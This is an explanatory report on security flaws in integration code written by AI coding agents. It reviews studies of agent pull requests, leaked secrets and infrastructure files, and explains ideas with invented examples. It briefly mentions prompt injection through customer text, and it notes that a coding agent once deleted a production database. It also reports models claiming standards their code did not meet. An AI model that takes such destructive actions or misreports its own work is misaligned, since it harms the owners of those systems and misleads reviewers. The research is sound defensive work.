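# Security debt in glue code that AI agents write for operational systems

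## What glue code does and how security debt builds up in it

Glue code, or integration code, connects existing systems. It takes data from one system, converts it if necessary and passes it to another. Examples include a script that copies orders from a web shop into an accounting package and a connector that sends a language model's output to a service that acts on it. Coding agents now write a good deal of glue code. These AI systems edit files, run commands and propose or make changes with little step-by-step direction.

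*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a Google paper, uses "glue code" to mean the supporting code that engineers write to get data into and out of general-purpose packages. It suggests that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code. The paper's concern is the cost of maintenance, because glue code ties a system to the quirks of one package and makes that package expensive to replace. It describes this as technical debt, a metaphor that the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 for the long-term costs of building quickly, and warns that hidden debt "compounds silently". As an example of the sudden harm old code can also do, it cites the trading firm Knight Capital, whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code that nobody had removed.

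Glue code matters for security because it has access to the systems it connects and carries data between them. A database and a payment service each have an owner, a login procedure and usually some checks on incoming data. A script that connects them has to log in to both, so it needs a secret (or credential) for each, meaning a password, key or token that lets a program act on a service. Each secret has a scope, the set of actions and systems it permits, and whoever controls the script can do anything the two scopes allow together. Some of the data the script carries may also come from strangers, such as a customer's message or an uploaded file. A script that holds these credentials and handles outside input may be only forty lines long and have no clear owner.

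Putting a language model between the systems makes this harder. *Don't huff the fumes* (2025), a blog post about agents as filler between IT systems, explains that natural language has no clear way to separate data from code. An ordinary program stores a customer's message as text, but a model may treat a sentence in that message as an instruction. The problem extends to MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to a model through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol.

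### A script for a ventilation fan

An invented and harmless example shows how the ordinary weaknesses get in. A facilities manager asks a coding agent for a script that keeps a meeting room comfortable. Every five minutes the script should read the room's temperature sensor, get a fan speed from a language model and send that speed to the ventilation controller. In outline, the agent's first version might come down to four lines:

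```
token = "building-admin-token"
temperature = read_sensor(token)
speed = ask_model("The room is at " + temperature + " degrees. What fan speed?")
set_fan(token, speed)
```

It works. The fan speeds up on warm afternoons, and a test for that behaviour passes.

However, the token is stored in the file as plain text. Anyone who can read the file can use it, and because version-control systems keep earlier versions, the token stays in the history even if the line is later deleted. The usual remedy is to keep secrets in a separate store, have the script fetch them when it runs, and replace any token that has already appeared in a file.

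This token also has far too much scope. The script only needs permission to read one sensor and set one fan, but the manager gave it an administrator's token because one was already available. The script can therefore change every setting in the building, perhaps including door locks and alarms. The excess scope causes no trouble until something else goes wrong, and then it lets the damage spread further.

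The glue code passes whatever the model returns straight to the controller. The model may return a sentence, or it may return 40, meaning 40% of full speed, when the controller expects a level from 0 to 5. Sculley and colleagues listed a similar warning sign in 2015: values passed as raw numbers with no record of what they mean. Checking the type and range, with a safe default, takes a few more lines of code. The check is worth adding because the controller drives an actuator, a device that turns a command into physical action, such as a valve, motor or relay. Such controllers are part of operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes, where a wrong value can damage equipment.

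The script also has no error handling. If the sensor fails to respond and the request has no time limit, the script may wait indefinitely while the fan stays at its last setting. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,600 AI-written commits (saved changes to a project) on the code-hosting platform GitHub and found the same omission in a search tool. An agent had added a web request without a timeout in December 2024, and the line was still in the latest version at the time of the study. The most frequent problem, with 41,374 instances, was error handling so broad that it can conceal failures. In one archiving program, the new code ignored any error in loading a file.

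The script's installation file lists the libraries it uses. If the file names a library without a version number, the dependency is unpinned, and each new installation fetches the latest release. A faulty release, or one that an attacker has tampered with, can then enter the building's systems without any change to the script. Pinning the version prevents this, but somebody must then remember to update it when a flaw in the library is discovered.

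Finally, the script keeps no log. When staff find the room at 14 degrees on a Monday morning, they cannot tell whether the sensor misread, the model returned a poor setting or someone else used the token.

Several of these are security smells, patterns in code that often signal a weakness but do not prove an exploitable one. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to gain access or cause harm. A smell can become a vulnerability without anyone changing the line that contains it. Liu and colleagues describe a small piece of glue code in which GitHub's Copilot assistant sent a fixed command through the system's shell to stop a service. The command was not necessarily exploitable as written, but it would have become dangerous if outside text had ever reached it, and a developer later removed the risky setting. A static scanner, which checks code against rules without running it, can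 flag such a pattern but often cannot determine whether outside text will ever reach it. The ventilation script carries a similar risk. If a colleague extends it six months later so that tenants' comments go into the question to the model, those comments can affect a machine through an administrator's token, even though the original four lines have hardly changed.

### From an instruction to a running system

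A coding agent usually works inside an account that somebody else set up, whether in a developer's terminal or on a cloud machine, and that account's permissions determine which of its commands succeed. If the developer can delete a database, the agent generally can too, unless someone has given it an account with fewer permissions or a sandbox, an environment closed off from the real systems. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) lists code repositories, terminals, browsers, package managers and test runners among the tools agents can now reach. According to the same paper, organisations must therefore decide who or what may act and what evidence a change needs before it merges.

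The agent works in a loop. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent reads and edits files and runs commands, and how the output of each step goes back into the text from which the model produces the next one. If a build fails, the agent can read the error message and try again. When the result looks finished, the agent opens a pull request, a proposed change to a codebase that a reviewer accepts, adjusts or rejects before any merge. After the merge, many organisations automatically deploy the new version to running systems. With infrastructure as code, meaning files that describe servers, networks and permissions, deployment creates or destroys the things described.

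Reviewing a pull request covers only its contents. It does not cover the commands that the agent runs while working, which take effect immediately.

Passing tests are also weak evidence that code is secure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) sorted failures in agent-written code by type, and in every confirmed case the code had passed the study's first two levels of checks but missed the security aim of the task. In 41 cases the agent had introduced a vulnerability that was not in the original code. Some of these were in configuration files, build scripts and test scaffolding that the agent had produced along the way. Many such files are glue code, and a reviewer who concentrates on the main program can easily skim past them.

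More than 40% of GitHub pull requests in September 2026, or 110 million, began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to the company's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, notes that the 40% is a minimum, because it counts only requests with a detectable agent draft, and that it does not measure lines of code. In a smaller sample, Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found a visible sign of an agent on 21% of 1,805 recent public pull requests. Among AI developers, Google attributes 75% of its new code to agents, as Sun and colleagues report, and Anthropic's model Claude writes 90% of that company's code, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). None of these figures separates glue code from other code or measures quality.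 Rojas also reports that 87% of agent-started requests change several files, compared with 79% of the rest, which can give reviewers more to check.

### Two meanings of security debt

In its broad sense, "security debt" means security weaknesses left in a running system, which accumulate when people and agents add them faster than anyone fixes them. Liu and colleagues use the term this way, and include insecure patterns that may become exploitable only after later changes. Veracode, which sells code-scanning and repair tools, defines it more narrowly in its *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) as known vulnerabilities left unresolved for more than a year. By that definition, 82% of organisations in its data had security debt, up from 74% a year earlier.

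In this report, "security debt" has the broad sense unless qualified, because that sense is more useful for glue code. The narrow sense counts only known vulnerabilities, so a script that nobody scans would have no debt by that measure, no matter how many administrator tokens it contains.

Veracode's figures show that developers fix flaws more slowly as the flaws age. Half of all flaws were gone within 243 days. At that pace, about an eighth would have been left after two years, but the actual share was about 28%. Liu and colleagues' data on AI-written code show a similar pattern. Of all the issues they tracked, 22.7% were still present in the latest version, and the share was almost the same, 22.8%, among those more than nine months old. Most of those issues concerned tidiness, and security problems made up under 5% of everything the AI commits introduced, so the survival rate for security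 flaws alone could differ. Veracode did not measure the effect of AI, so its figures are best taken as a baseline for software in general.

### How the backlog grows

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that an organisation's agents write 50 scripts a month, that each script brings 0.4 flaws on average, and that staff fix 15 flaws a month. The backlog then grows by

50 × 0.4 − 15 = 5 flaws a month, or 60 a year.

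Now the agents' output doubles while staff fix as many flaws as before:

100 × 0.4 − 15 = 25 flaws a month, or 300 a year.

The backlog grows five times as fast even though the scripts are no worse than before, because the same 15 fixes a month now offset a much smaller share of the new flaws. To keep the backlog from growing, staff would have to fix 40 flaws a month, or the average would have to fall to 0.15 flaws per script.

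A count of security debt in the narrow sense, which includes only flaws open for more than a year, would stay at zero for some time. In the slower of the two cases, 60 flaws are open after the first year, but none is more than a year old. If staff always fix the newest flaws first, the older ones start to pass the one-year mark early in the second year. If they fix the oldest first, no flaw passes that mark for four years, and by then 240 are open.

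The assumption most open to doubt is the constant 15. Veracode reports fixing capacity as a proportion, and the median organisation fixes around 10% of its flaws a month. If staff fixed a tenth of open flaws each month, the backlog would stop growing at 200 flaws in the first case and at 400 in the second. That is a much milder prospect, but it requires the number of fixes to rise with the backlog. Agents can do some of the fixing, but the AI-written commits that Liu and colleagues examined added about 1.5 security issues for each one they removed.

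The 0.4 is unlikely to stay constant either, since agents copy from the code around them. Sun and colleagues gave five agents identical tasks in two versions of real C and C++ projects, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When that code was insecure, the share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower on average, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91% to 42%. In a second experiment, closer to everyday glue code, three agents wrote new web services next to existing ones that the new service did not depend on. The effect was far smaller. Insecure existing services lowered the share of correct and secure results by 3.4 percentage points compared with having no existing services, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

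Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. When asked to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. Warnings against copying bugs from existing code reduced the copying in most cases but did not end it. An organisation with hundreds of similar scripts may therefore gain more from repairing the one that agents are most likely to imitate than from repairing any other, because that repair can also reduce flaws in future scripts.

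### A flaw, a command and a piece of advice

Three different kinds of event can all end up being described as an AI coding failure. The ventilation script can illustrate each of them.

The arithmetic above describes one case, in which the agent leaves a flaw in the code. It writes the administrator's token into the script, the team merges the change, and months later an outsider finds the token and uses it. The agent may no longer be in use by then. Scanning, review or later repair could have caught the problem.

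In another, the agent runs a harmful command once while setting up the script, which resets the ventilation controller and erases the building's schedules. The files may contain no flaw afterwards, so reviewing the pull request would not help. An account with fewer permissions, a required confirmation before destructive commands, or a backup would have helped.

An engineer might also ask an AI assistant how to restart the controller, receive the wrong procedure and carry it out. The assistant has no access to the controller in this case, so the safeguards that matter are the engineer's own checks and any limits on the engineer's account.

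Of the three events, only the flaw left in the code adds directly to security debt, but existing debt can make the other two worse. For example, erasing the schedules requires an account with permission to do so. If the work never required that permission, it was a weakness that somebody had left in place.

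## Security flaws found in agent-written pull requests

Researchers were measuring flaws in AI-written code before coding agents came into use. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave GitHub's Copilot 89 unfinished programs and asked for up to 25 completions of each. About 40% of the resulting 1,689 programs were vulnerable. The researchers wrote each task so that a naive solution could contain one particular weakness and checked only for that weakness, so the 40% is not a rate for ordinary programming. They did not test whether anyone could exploit the flaws. Copilot, then a preview product, suggested lines that a developer chose to insert or ignore, whereas today's agents edit whole projects and run what they write.

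### The AIDev pull requests

Several newer studies of agents' work in real projects draw on AIDev, a public dataset. It contains 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened on GitHub before August 2025 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026). For 33,596 of these, from 2,807 of the more popular projects, the dataset also includes the changed lines, reviews and comments. Codex opened 21,799 of the requests in this subset and Claude Code only 459, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), so averages over the subset mostly reflect Codex. They also reflect the agents of mid-2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

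Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, used AIDev to look for security smells in the files where a mistake can do the most damage: infrastructure as code, shell scripts, files that hold secrets, and the configuration for continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests each change. Much of this is glue code. They kept only added lines and ended up with 16,112 file changes in 4,022 pull requests.

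Two openly available language models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, then read the changes. The models gave each smell a category, a severity and a reason, and the researchers counted a smell if either model reported it. The results of this method, called "LLM-as-a-judge", depend on how accurate the models are, so people also labelled 376 of the changes as a check. They worked independently, and a third author settled disagreements, according to *Trust but Verify*, a blog post about the study (Vaughan, 2026).

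Judged against the human labels, about 91% of what the models flagged was correct (precision 0.908), and they found about 78% of what the people had found (recall 0.775), so they missed more than they wrongly flagged. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.789. If the same error rates hold for the whole set, the true number of changes with a smell is about 17% higher than the models' count (0.908 ÷ 0.775 ≈ 1.17). This check shows only that the models identify smells much as people do, not that the smells are dangerous.

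The models found at least one smell in 1,563 of the 4,022 pull requests, or 38.9%. The share ranged from 34.9% for Codex to 45.5% for Copilot, and from 31.8% in Python projects to 55.3% in JavaScript projects. It reached 53.6% among requests of a thousand lines or more, which contain more code in which a smell can occur. The differences between agents may therefore come partly from the size and type of the tasks that developers gave them, and are a weak basis for choosing between them.

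### Supply-chain smells

Of the 8,701 smells, 7,160 (82.3%) concern supply-chain integrity, meaning whether the outside code that a project fetches is the code its developers intended to use. The unpinned library in the ventilation script is one example. Another, also invented, comes from a town library whose website rebuilds its calendar of events every night. An agent writes the file that controls the rebuild, and the file includes this line:

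```
uses: example-org/publish-calendar@v2
```

The line fetches a small program that another organisation maintains. The "v2" is a tag, a label that the organisation can move to different code at any time, so tonight's rebuild may run code that nobody at the library has seen.

This does harm only if someone takes over the outside project or its owner publishes a faulty version, and the library's rebuild then runs before anybody notices, with access to something valuable such as the website's password. On an ordinary night, the tag points to the same code as before, or to a bug fix, and the calendar appears as usual. Most supply-chain smells are likewise not live vulnerabilities, because the line itself contains nothing an outsider could use today. As in the ventilation script, the remedy is pinning, here by replacing the tag with the identifier of one exact version.

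The total of 7,160 smells also makes the problem look more varied than it is. Flagged pull requests contained 5.6 smells each on average, but several smells can come from the same repeated mistake. For example, a file that fetches six outside programs by tag can produce six smells, and correcting the template that the agent copies could remove all of them.

Sakib and colleagues found far fewer of the remaining smells. They counted 835 cases of excessive privilege, such as containers that run with administrator rights or automated builds with overly broad permissions, and 294 possible secrets. Another 412 smells were weak settings such as a debug mode left on, services open to too much of the network, and unencrypted or weakly encrypted connections. Hard-coded credentials made up 99.6% of the findings that the models rated critical, so the most common smells and the most serious ones hardly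 overlap. The counts also don't show how risks combine. A tag that somebody else can move is a much larger risk in a build that holds an administrator's token than in one that can only publish a calendar.

### Who introduced the secrets

Sakib and colleagues then checked the possible secrets more closely and found that only 74 (27.2%) of the 272 they kept as labelled secrets were genuine credentials. The others presumably included placeholders and passwords for test systems, which can look like real credentials. People had introduced 50 of the genuine secrets (67.6%) and agents 24 (32.4%).

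An agent's pull request often contains work by people too. For example, a developer may commit a key while trying to get a failing deployment running. In this sample, people added about two genuine secrets for every one that an agent added, which is evidence against the claim that agents are the main source of leaked secrets, at least in files of this kind.

However, these figures do not show whether people or agents are more careful, because that depends on how much code each wrote. If people wrote a fifth of the added lines, they leaked secrets at about eight times the agents' rate per line. If people wrote four fifths, the agents' rate was almost twice theirs.

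It can also be hard to tell who wrote a commit. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that Copilot and Devin have their own bot accounts, but pull requests from Codex, Cursor or Claude Code appear under the name of the developer who started the agent. A count based on account names would therefore attribute some of the agents' work to people. A developer and an agent can also both contribute to a leak, for example when the developer pastes a key into a prompt and the agent copies it into a file.

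An agent opened every pull request in the study, so the 67.6% does not measure how often people leak secrets when they work without agents. Sakib and colleagues suggest that working with agents may make developers less vigilant, while Vaughan presents review fatigue as the cause of the leaks. To test either idea, researchers would need the same kinds of files from pull requests that people wrote without agents. Suitable data may exist, because *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* compared the AIDev pull requests with 6,618 human ones from roughly the same months.

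By contrast, GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for detecting secrets, reported that AI-assisted commits on public GitHub leaked secrets at twice the human rate in 2025, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026). AI-assisted commits could leak secrets more often than other commits even if people add most of the secrets found in agents' pull requests. The two findings may also rely on different classifications. If a developer accepts an assistant's suggestion and commits it, the commit may be labeled AI-assisted in one count and human in the other.

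Existing review missed 60 of the 74 genuine secrets (81.1%) before the changes went in. The poster by Sakib and colleagues attributes the warnings about the other 14 entirely to tools, including four from the review tool Qodo and three each from GitHub Advanced Security and Copilot, and none to human reviewers.

Some of the 60 may not have been missed, because a chart on the same poster labels them "silently removed". A key that a developer noticed and deleted without comment could still count as missed. Somebody would have to replace even a deleted key, as with the token in the ventilation script.

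The 74 genuine secrets in this sample appeared in at most 1.8% of the 4,022 pull requests. But one key can give access to a whole service, so a low rate is less reassuring for secrets than for untidy code.

### Comparisons with human code

*Our new report* (2025) by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code review tool, compares 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI co-authorship with 150 that did not. The AI group averaged 10.83 issues per request, and the human group averaged 6.45. The company advertises a security figure of "up to 2.74×", but the overall difference in security issues was about 1.5 times, according to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*.

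CodeRabbit has a commercial reason to find many problems, and it classified the findings by its own scheme. It rated more than three quarters of the issues in the human group as critical or major, about five per pull request, so either those 150 requests were unusually bad or the threshold for "major" is low. The company acknowledges that it could not confirm whether people or AI wrote the code. Unmarked AI code in the human group would tend to make the real difference look smaller. However, counting issues per request makes longer requests look worse, even if each line is just as good.

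Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and ran Semgrep, a static scanner, on the changed files before and after each commit. Agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many security findings per line of source code as human commits, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. For libraries with known vulnerabilities, the agents' rates were 1.10 times the human rate overall and 1.15 times for serious cases. These figures are adjusted for differences between projects and file types.

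This is better evidence than CodeRabbit's, and it suggests a modest gap that widens for serious findings. Here too, the scanner will have raised some false alarms and missed some real flaws. Xia and Miller also checked how often developers later changed a line to fix a security problem. The rate was 1.20 times as high for agents' lines, but the uncertainty range was 0.82 to 1.75, so there may be no difference.

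The gap was much larger in *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of developers' real sessions with coding agents. Commits from "vibe coding", in which the agent writes practically everything, introduced Semgrep-detectable flaws at about 3.8 times the rate of human-only commits and about 3.2 times the rate of commits that people and agents wrote together. People who leave all the code to an agent may differ from other developers in experience or in the projects they choose, which could explain part of the difference. Still, the lower rate for shared work is a reason not to treat "AI-assisted" code as a single category.

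### Why the rates differ

DryRun Security, another company that sells code scanning, published the highest rate. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes DryRun's experiment from early 2026, in which Claude Code, Codex and Gemini each built a web app for tracking children's allergies and a racing game through a series of pull requests. The instructions did not mention security. DryRun's own product found 143 issues, and 26 of the 30 pull requests (87%) contained at least one. The company did not report giving the same task to human developers.

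Many of the issues were logic errors. For instance, all three versions of the game accepted scores and balances from the player's browser without checking them on the server. Two others were typical failures of glue code. The agents wrote a working login check for ordinary web requests but did not connect it to the live channel that the game also used. They also wrote code to limit repeated requests but never connected it. A reviewer who searched the project for a login check would have found one and might well have stopped looking.

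Final scans found 53 issues across the six finished programs, so the 143 issues did not all remain at the end. Each version of the game, which had started with no issues, ended with between six and eight. Each version of the web app, which had started with nine, ended with between eight and 13, some of which may have been there from the start.

Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) report an apparently opposite result in *The Quiet Contributions*. They took 4,762 AIDev pull requests to Python projects that developers had merged or closed without comment, and ran Semgrep on each project before and after the change. The number of vulnerabilities stayed the same in 98.53% of cases, so only about 70 requests raised or lowered it. Codex had opened 4,557 of the requests, so the results mostly reflect one agent.

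A request with an unchanged flaw count may still have introduced a flaw, since fixing another would offset it. Among the accepted requests from Cursor, 9.8% introduced a failure to limit resource use, and 9.8% fixed the same weakness. Similar matches appeared for most of the other agents. Hasan and colleagues checked the matches by hand and concluded that they were probably coincidences. The comparison may also have counted an old flaw as both fixed and introduced when a request moved or edited the line that contained it.

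| Source | Material | What counts | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakib and colleagues | Added lines in high-risk files | Smells that either model reports | 38.9% of requests affected | No |
| Help Net Security, on DryRun | Requests for two applications | Issues that DryRun's product reports | 87% of requests affected | No |
| Hasan and colleagues | Python projects before and after a request | Net change in Semgrep findings | 1.47% of requests changed the count | No |
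| CodeRabbit | 470 open-source requests | Issues of all kinds, including readability | 10.83 issues per request, against 6.45 | Yes |
| Xia and Miller | Commits in 182 projects | Semgrep findings per line | 1.14 times the human rate | Yes |

Another invented change to the library's calendar shows how much the findings depend on the method. In a single pull request, an agent adds a build file that fetches six outside programs by tag, moves a Python function that already handled file names unsafely, and adds a page where anyone can delete events without logging in. Sakib and colleagues' method would report six smells in the build file. Hasan and colleagues' method applies only Python rules, so it would not flag the tags. It would find the unsafe function both before and after the change, probably not detect the missing login, and record no difference. DryRun's product checks for missing access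 controls and would probably report the deletion page, the most urgent of the three problems.

Whether researchers read the code or test it also affects what they count as a flaw. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had the two agents build the same web app in 12 sessions, then ran 33 exploit tests on the finished code. They concluded that the overall scores mostly reflected the framework, the ready-made software underlying each app. A safe framework can make up for an agent's omission, and a scan of only the agent's code may not show this.

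Sakib and colleagues' poster gives a flag rate of 87.6% for continuous-integration and Docker files, while Vaughan's account of the same study gives about 36% for each type. The rates may differ because the higher one refers to whole pull requests and the lower one to single file changes.

File selection has an equally large effect. Vaughan gives a rate of 2.2% for ordinary application settings, so including more of those files would have lowered the average. The 4,022 requests equal 12% of the 33,596 for which AIDev holds changed lines. If they all came from that set, the 1,563 flagged requests make up less than 5% of it, and nobody checked the rest in this study. The 38.9% is therefore a rate for pull requests that touch high-risk files, not for everything agents write. It is the most relevant of these figures for glue code, but it needs to be compared with a human rate for the same kinds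 of file.

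## Infrastructure files written by models, compared with those written by people

Sakib and colleagues could not say whether people would have made fewer mistakes in the same kinds of file. Several studies from 2026 make that comparison for infrastructure as code, meaning files that describe how systems should be set up. A tool such as Terraform reads the files and changes the real systems to match.

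Suppose that staff at the town library need to reach its catalogue database from their desks. An agent adds a firewall rule, which in outline reads:

```
resource "aws_security_group_rule" "catalogue" {
  type        = "ingress"
  from_port   = 5432
  to_port     = 5432
  cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
}
```

The last setting should contain the address range of the library's own network, but the value here admits connections from every address on the internet. A flaw in ordinary code often stays harmless until a particular input reaches it, but this one takes effect when the library applies the file. Terraform sends the rule to the cloud provider, and strangers can then try to connect to the database, with perhaps only a password to keep them out. Correcting the line later has no effect until somebody applies the file again.

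If a file leaves out a setting, the provider uses its default. If the file does not mention access logs, for example, the organisation may have none and not notice until it needs them. Terraform can also delete what it manages, and a coding agent using it has deleted a production database. Before making any change, Terraform can print a plan of what it would create, alter or destroy. A person can then stop the change, unless the organisation applies merged changes automatically.

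People made these mistakes long before agents did. In 2019 Akond Rahman and colleagues described seven recurring security smells in scripts for Puppet, a tool for configuring servers, and they later found two more in scripts for the similar tools Ansible and Chef, as *GLITCH* (2022) recounts. The nine include hard-coded secrets, empty passwords, administrator rights by default and services open to any address. *Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (2019) reports 46,600 smells in 50,323 scripts, nearly one per script, including 7,849 hard-coded passwords. Counts of models' mistakes are therefore hard to interpret without counts from the same scanners for scripts written by people.

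### Findings per declared resource

Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, provides such a count. The paper's benchmark, GenIaC-SecBench, contains 100 descriptions of systems to set up, 60 of them simple tasks with a single cloud service and 40 with many connected parts. Shaw tested 12 configurations of nine models from six companies, with some models run in more than one reasoning mode. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as well as small ones that run locally. Each configuration had one attempt per task and no tools. The general instructions specified production-ready files and did not mention security.

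Shaw compared 1,196 infrastructure files written by models with 634 human-written files from three public repositories. Shaw ran three static scanners (Checkov, Trivy and KICS) on both groups with the same settings.

The main measure is the number of findings per declared resource. A resource is one item that the file describes, such as a storage bucket or a firewall rule. If a file declares four resources and the scanners report three, four and one findings, its density is

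(3 + 4 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2 findings per resource.

Two or three scanners may report the same missing setting, so a density of 2 does not mean two separate mistakes per resource. These duplicate reports inflate the figures for both people and models, but they affect the ratio between those figures less.

File size matters much more. In the human files, findings per resource fall from 4.51 in files with one resource to 1.10 in files with twenty or more. This may be because long files contain many minor items, such as network routes, that few scanner rules cover. An engineer who wrote only one-resource files would therefore look about four times worse than an equally careful engineer who wrote only files with twenty or more.

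The human files declared 5.31 resources on average, while the models' files declared about three for the simple tasks and about 50 for the complex ones. The result of a direct comparison therefore depends heavily on which tasks are used. Claude Opus 4.6 looks better than the human files on the complex tasks, with a median density of 0.68 against 1.00, but four times worse on the simple tasks, with a median of 4.00.

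Shaw therefore compared files only with others of similar size. Every configuration then had between 3.21 and 3.87 times the human density, and the pooled figure was 3.50. The gap was widest in files that declared a single resource, where models had 4.9 times the human density. The ratio was between 1.8 and 2.4 in each of the size groups from two to twenty resources. In files with twenty or more, it was 1.4, and the difference was not statistically significant.

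The configurations differ so little that switching models would probably not have helped much. Shaw also points out that reviewers are least likely to read short files carefully. A five-line storage definition looks obviously correct, and much glue code is about that long.

The size of the gap is less certain than the narrow range suggests. The pooled ratio of 3.50 is higher than the ratio in every size group except the first, so one-resource files must have a large effect on it. Those files are also the most likely to be miscounted. Shaw's program found an average of only 0.90 resources in the models' CloudFormation files and 1.15 in their Kubernetes files, and Shaw acknowledges that it undercounts in these formats, which account for 240 of the 1,196 files. If the program finds one resource in a file that has five, it puts the file in the one-resource group and calculates five times the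 true density.

In Terraform, where the count is most reliable, the models' files still averaged 4.60 findings per resource, compared with 2.75 for the human ones. The models' files were also much longer on average, which should have lowered their density of findings. The models' disadvantage is therefore probably real, though the figure of 4.9 may be too high for the shortest files.

Trivy and KICS, which grade findings by severity, rated only about 18% of theirs as critical or high. Many of the files would have failed before reaching a real system, since only 27% to 35% of those from the larger models passed a format validity check. A coding agent would normally see the error and try again, but Shaw tested only single attempts, so the results don't show whether the corrected files would be safer.

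Giving the model more time to reason narrowed the gap only slightly. On the simple tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 13.2% fewer findings per resource with its built-in extended thinking than without it. Instructing it to think step by step made no measurable difference. The model spent a median of just 29 tokens (short pieces of text) on extended thinking in these tasks, so the result is weak evidence of what longer reasoning could achieve.

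### What the prompts asked for

Of the 100 scenarios, 52 specified something insecure, such as a server with a public address and an open port for remote login. Another 33 specified a protective setting, such as a private storage bucket, and the other 15 described only the function. When a scanner flags a port that the prompt specified should be open, the finding shows that the model followed instructions, but not what it would have done without them.

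The first version of Shaw's paper wrongly described all the prompts as purely functional. Shaw corrected this after an outside researcher examined the released files and noticed the error. The researcher also independently classified the 100 scenarios, labelling 49 insecure, 41 protective and 10 functional. The two classifications agree on 75 scenarios. Most disagreements concern complex tasks that contain both insecure and protective requests, such as private database connections alongside a public website.

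The choice of classification changes the results considerably:

| What the prompt describes | Ratio to human density, Shaw's classification | Ratio to human density, outside classification |
|---|---|---|
| An insecure state | 3.72 | 3.73 |
| A protective state | 2.39 | 3.38 |
| Only the function | 4.01 | 2.50 |
| All prompts | 3.50 | 3.50 |

Models did worst under Shaw's classification when the prompt described only the function, but best under the other classification. This group contains 149 files under Shaw's classification and 103 under the other, or about nine to twelve per configuration, so moving a few scenarios from one group to another can change the result. Shaw therefore makes no claim about how secure the models' files are by default.

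The results still support a more modest conclusion, that the prompts asking for something insecure do not alone explain the gap. Without those prompts, every configuration has at least 2.4 times the human density under either classification.

The human files remain an imperfect comparison because they were not written for Shaw's 100 tasks. Many are curated examples, which might be unusually tidy or bare. To measure default behaviour properly, researchers would need to give people and models the same functional descriptions, with no hint about security.

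Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026), in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, studied the opposite case, in which the user asks for security. They wrote 89 scenarios based on insecure patterns in real GitHub files, each likely to lead a model into a mistake. One asked for passwords to be protected with SHA1, an outdated method. Only 7% of the scripts from each model, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were secure. Adding the word "secure" to the request raised this to 17% for GPT-4o and 8% for Gemini.

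The word had more effect on warnings. The share of GPT-4o's scripts that were insecure and came without a warning fell from 75% to 44%, and Gemini's fell from 56% to 34%. A warning is useful only if somebody reads it, and nobody may get the chance if an agent writes and applies a file in one run. The models are old and the scenarios were deliberately awkward, so the 7% should not be read as the rate for everyday requests. Still, the small improvement suggests that asking for security in general is a poor substitute for naming the settings that matter.

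### Ansible roles with and without written rules

In *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026) at the University of Waikato tested what happens when the prompt names security smells. They used Ansible, which installs and configures software on servers. Without mentioning security, they first asked 16 models for a role, a reusable set of Ansible instructions, that would install the web server Tomcat. They compared the results with 119 human-written roles from Ansible Galaxy, a public collection.

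None of the models used Ansible Vault, the standard way to encrypt secrets in Ansible, and the roles contained passwords or other sensitive data as plain text. Only Claude Opus 4 included error handling, and six models did not set file permissions. Only Perplexity's Sonar beat the average for all 135 roles on a security score from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

However, the difference in that score was small. The averages calculated from the published figures are about 0.60 for the models and 0.64 for the humans. This score and Shaw's density measure different things, so the gaps cannot be compared directly, but there is no sign of a threefold difference here. Each model wrote only one role, and another attempt might have scored differently.

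Konala and colleagues then asked the models whether their code followed any recognised standards. Seven models named suitable standards, but the roles they wrote had a slightly lower average security score (0.599) than those written by the six models that claimed no standard (0.618). This suggests that code still needs checking when a model says it follows good practice.

In the second part, the prompt listed requirements that combined good Ansible practice with rules from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes recommended settings for common software. There were 21 CIS rules for Tomcat and seven for the database MongoDB. One rule restricts who can read the server's logs. The researchers installed the results on test machines and checked the running systems with CIS's own tool.

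Konala and colleagues count four of the 16 models as successful. The other 12 failed to produce working code that met the requirements. Claude Opus 4 met 95.2% of the rules for Tomcat (20 out of 21) and all seven for MongoDB. Claude Sonnet 3.7 met 85.7% for both. Pixtral Large and Gemini 2.5 Pro also met 85.7% for MongoDB, but only 47.1% and 38.1%, respectively, for Tomcat. All four successful models now used Ansible Vault.

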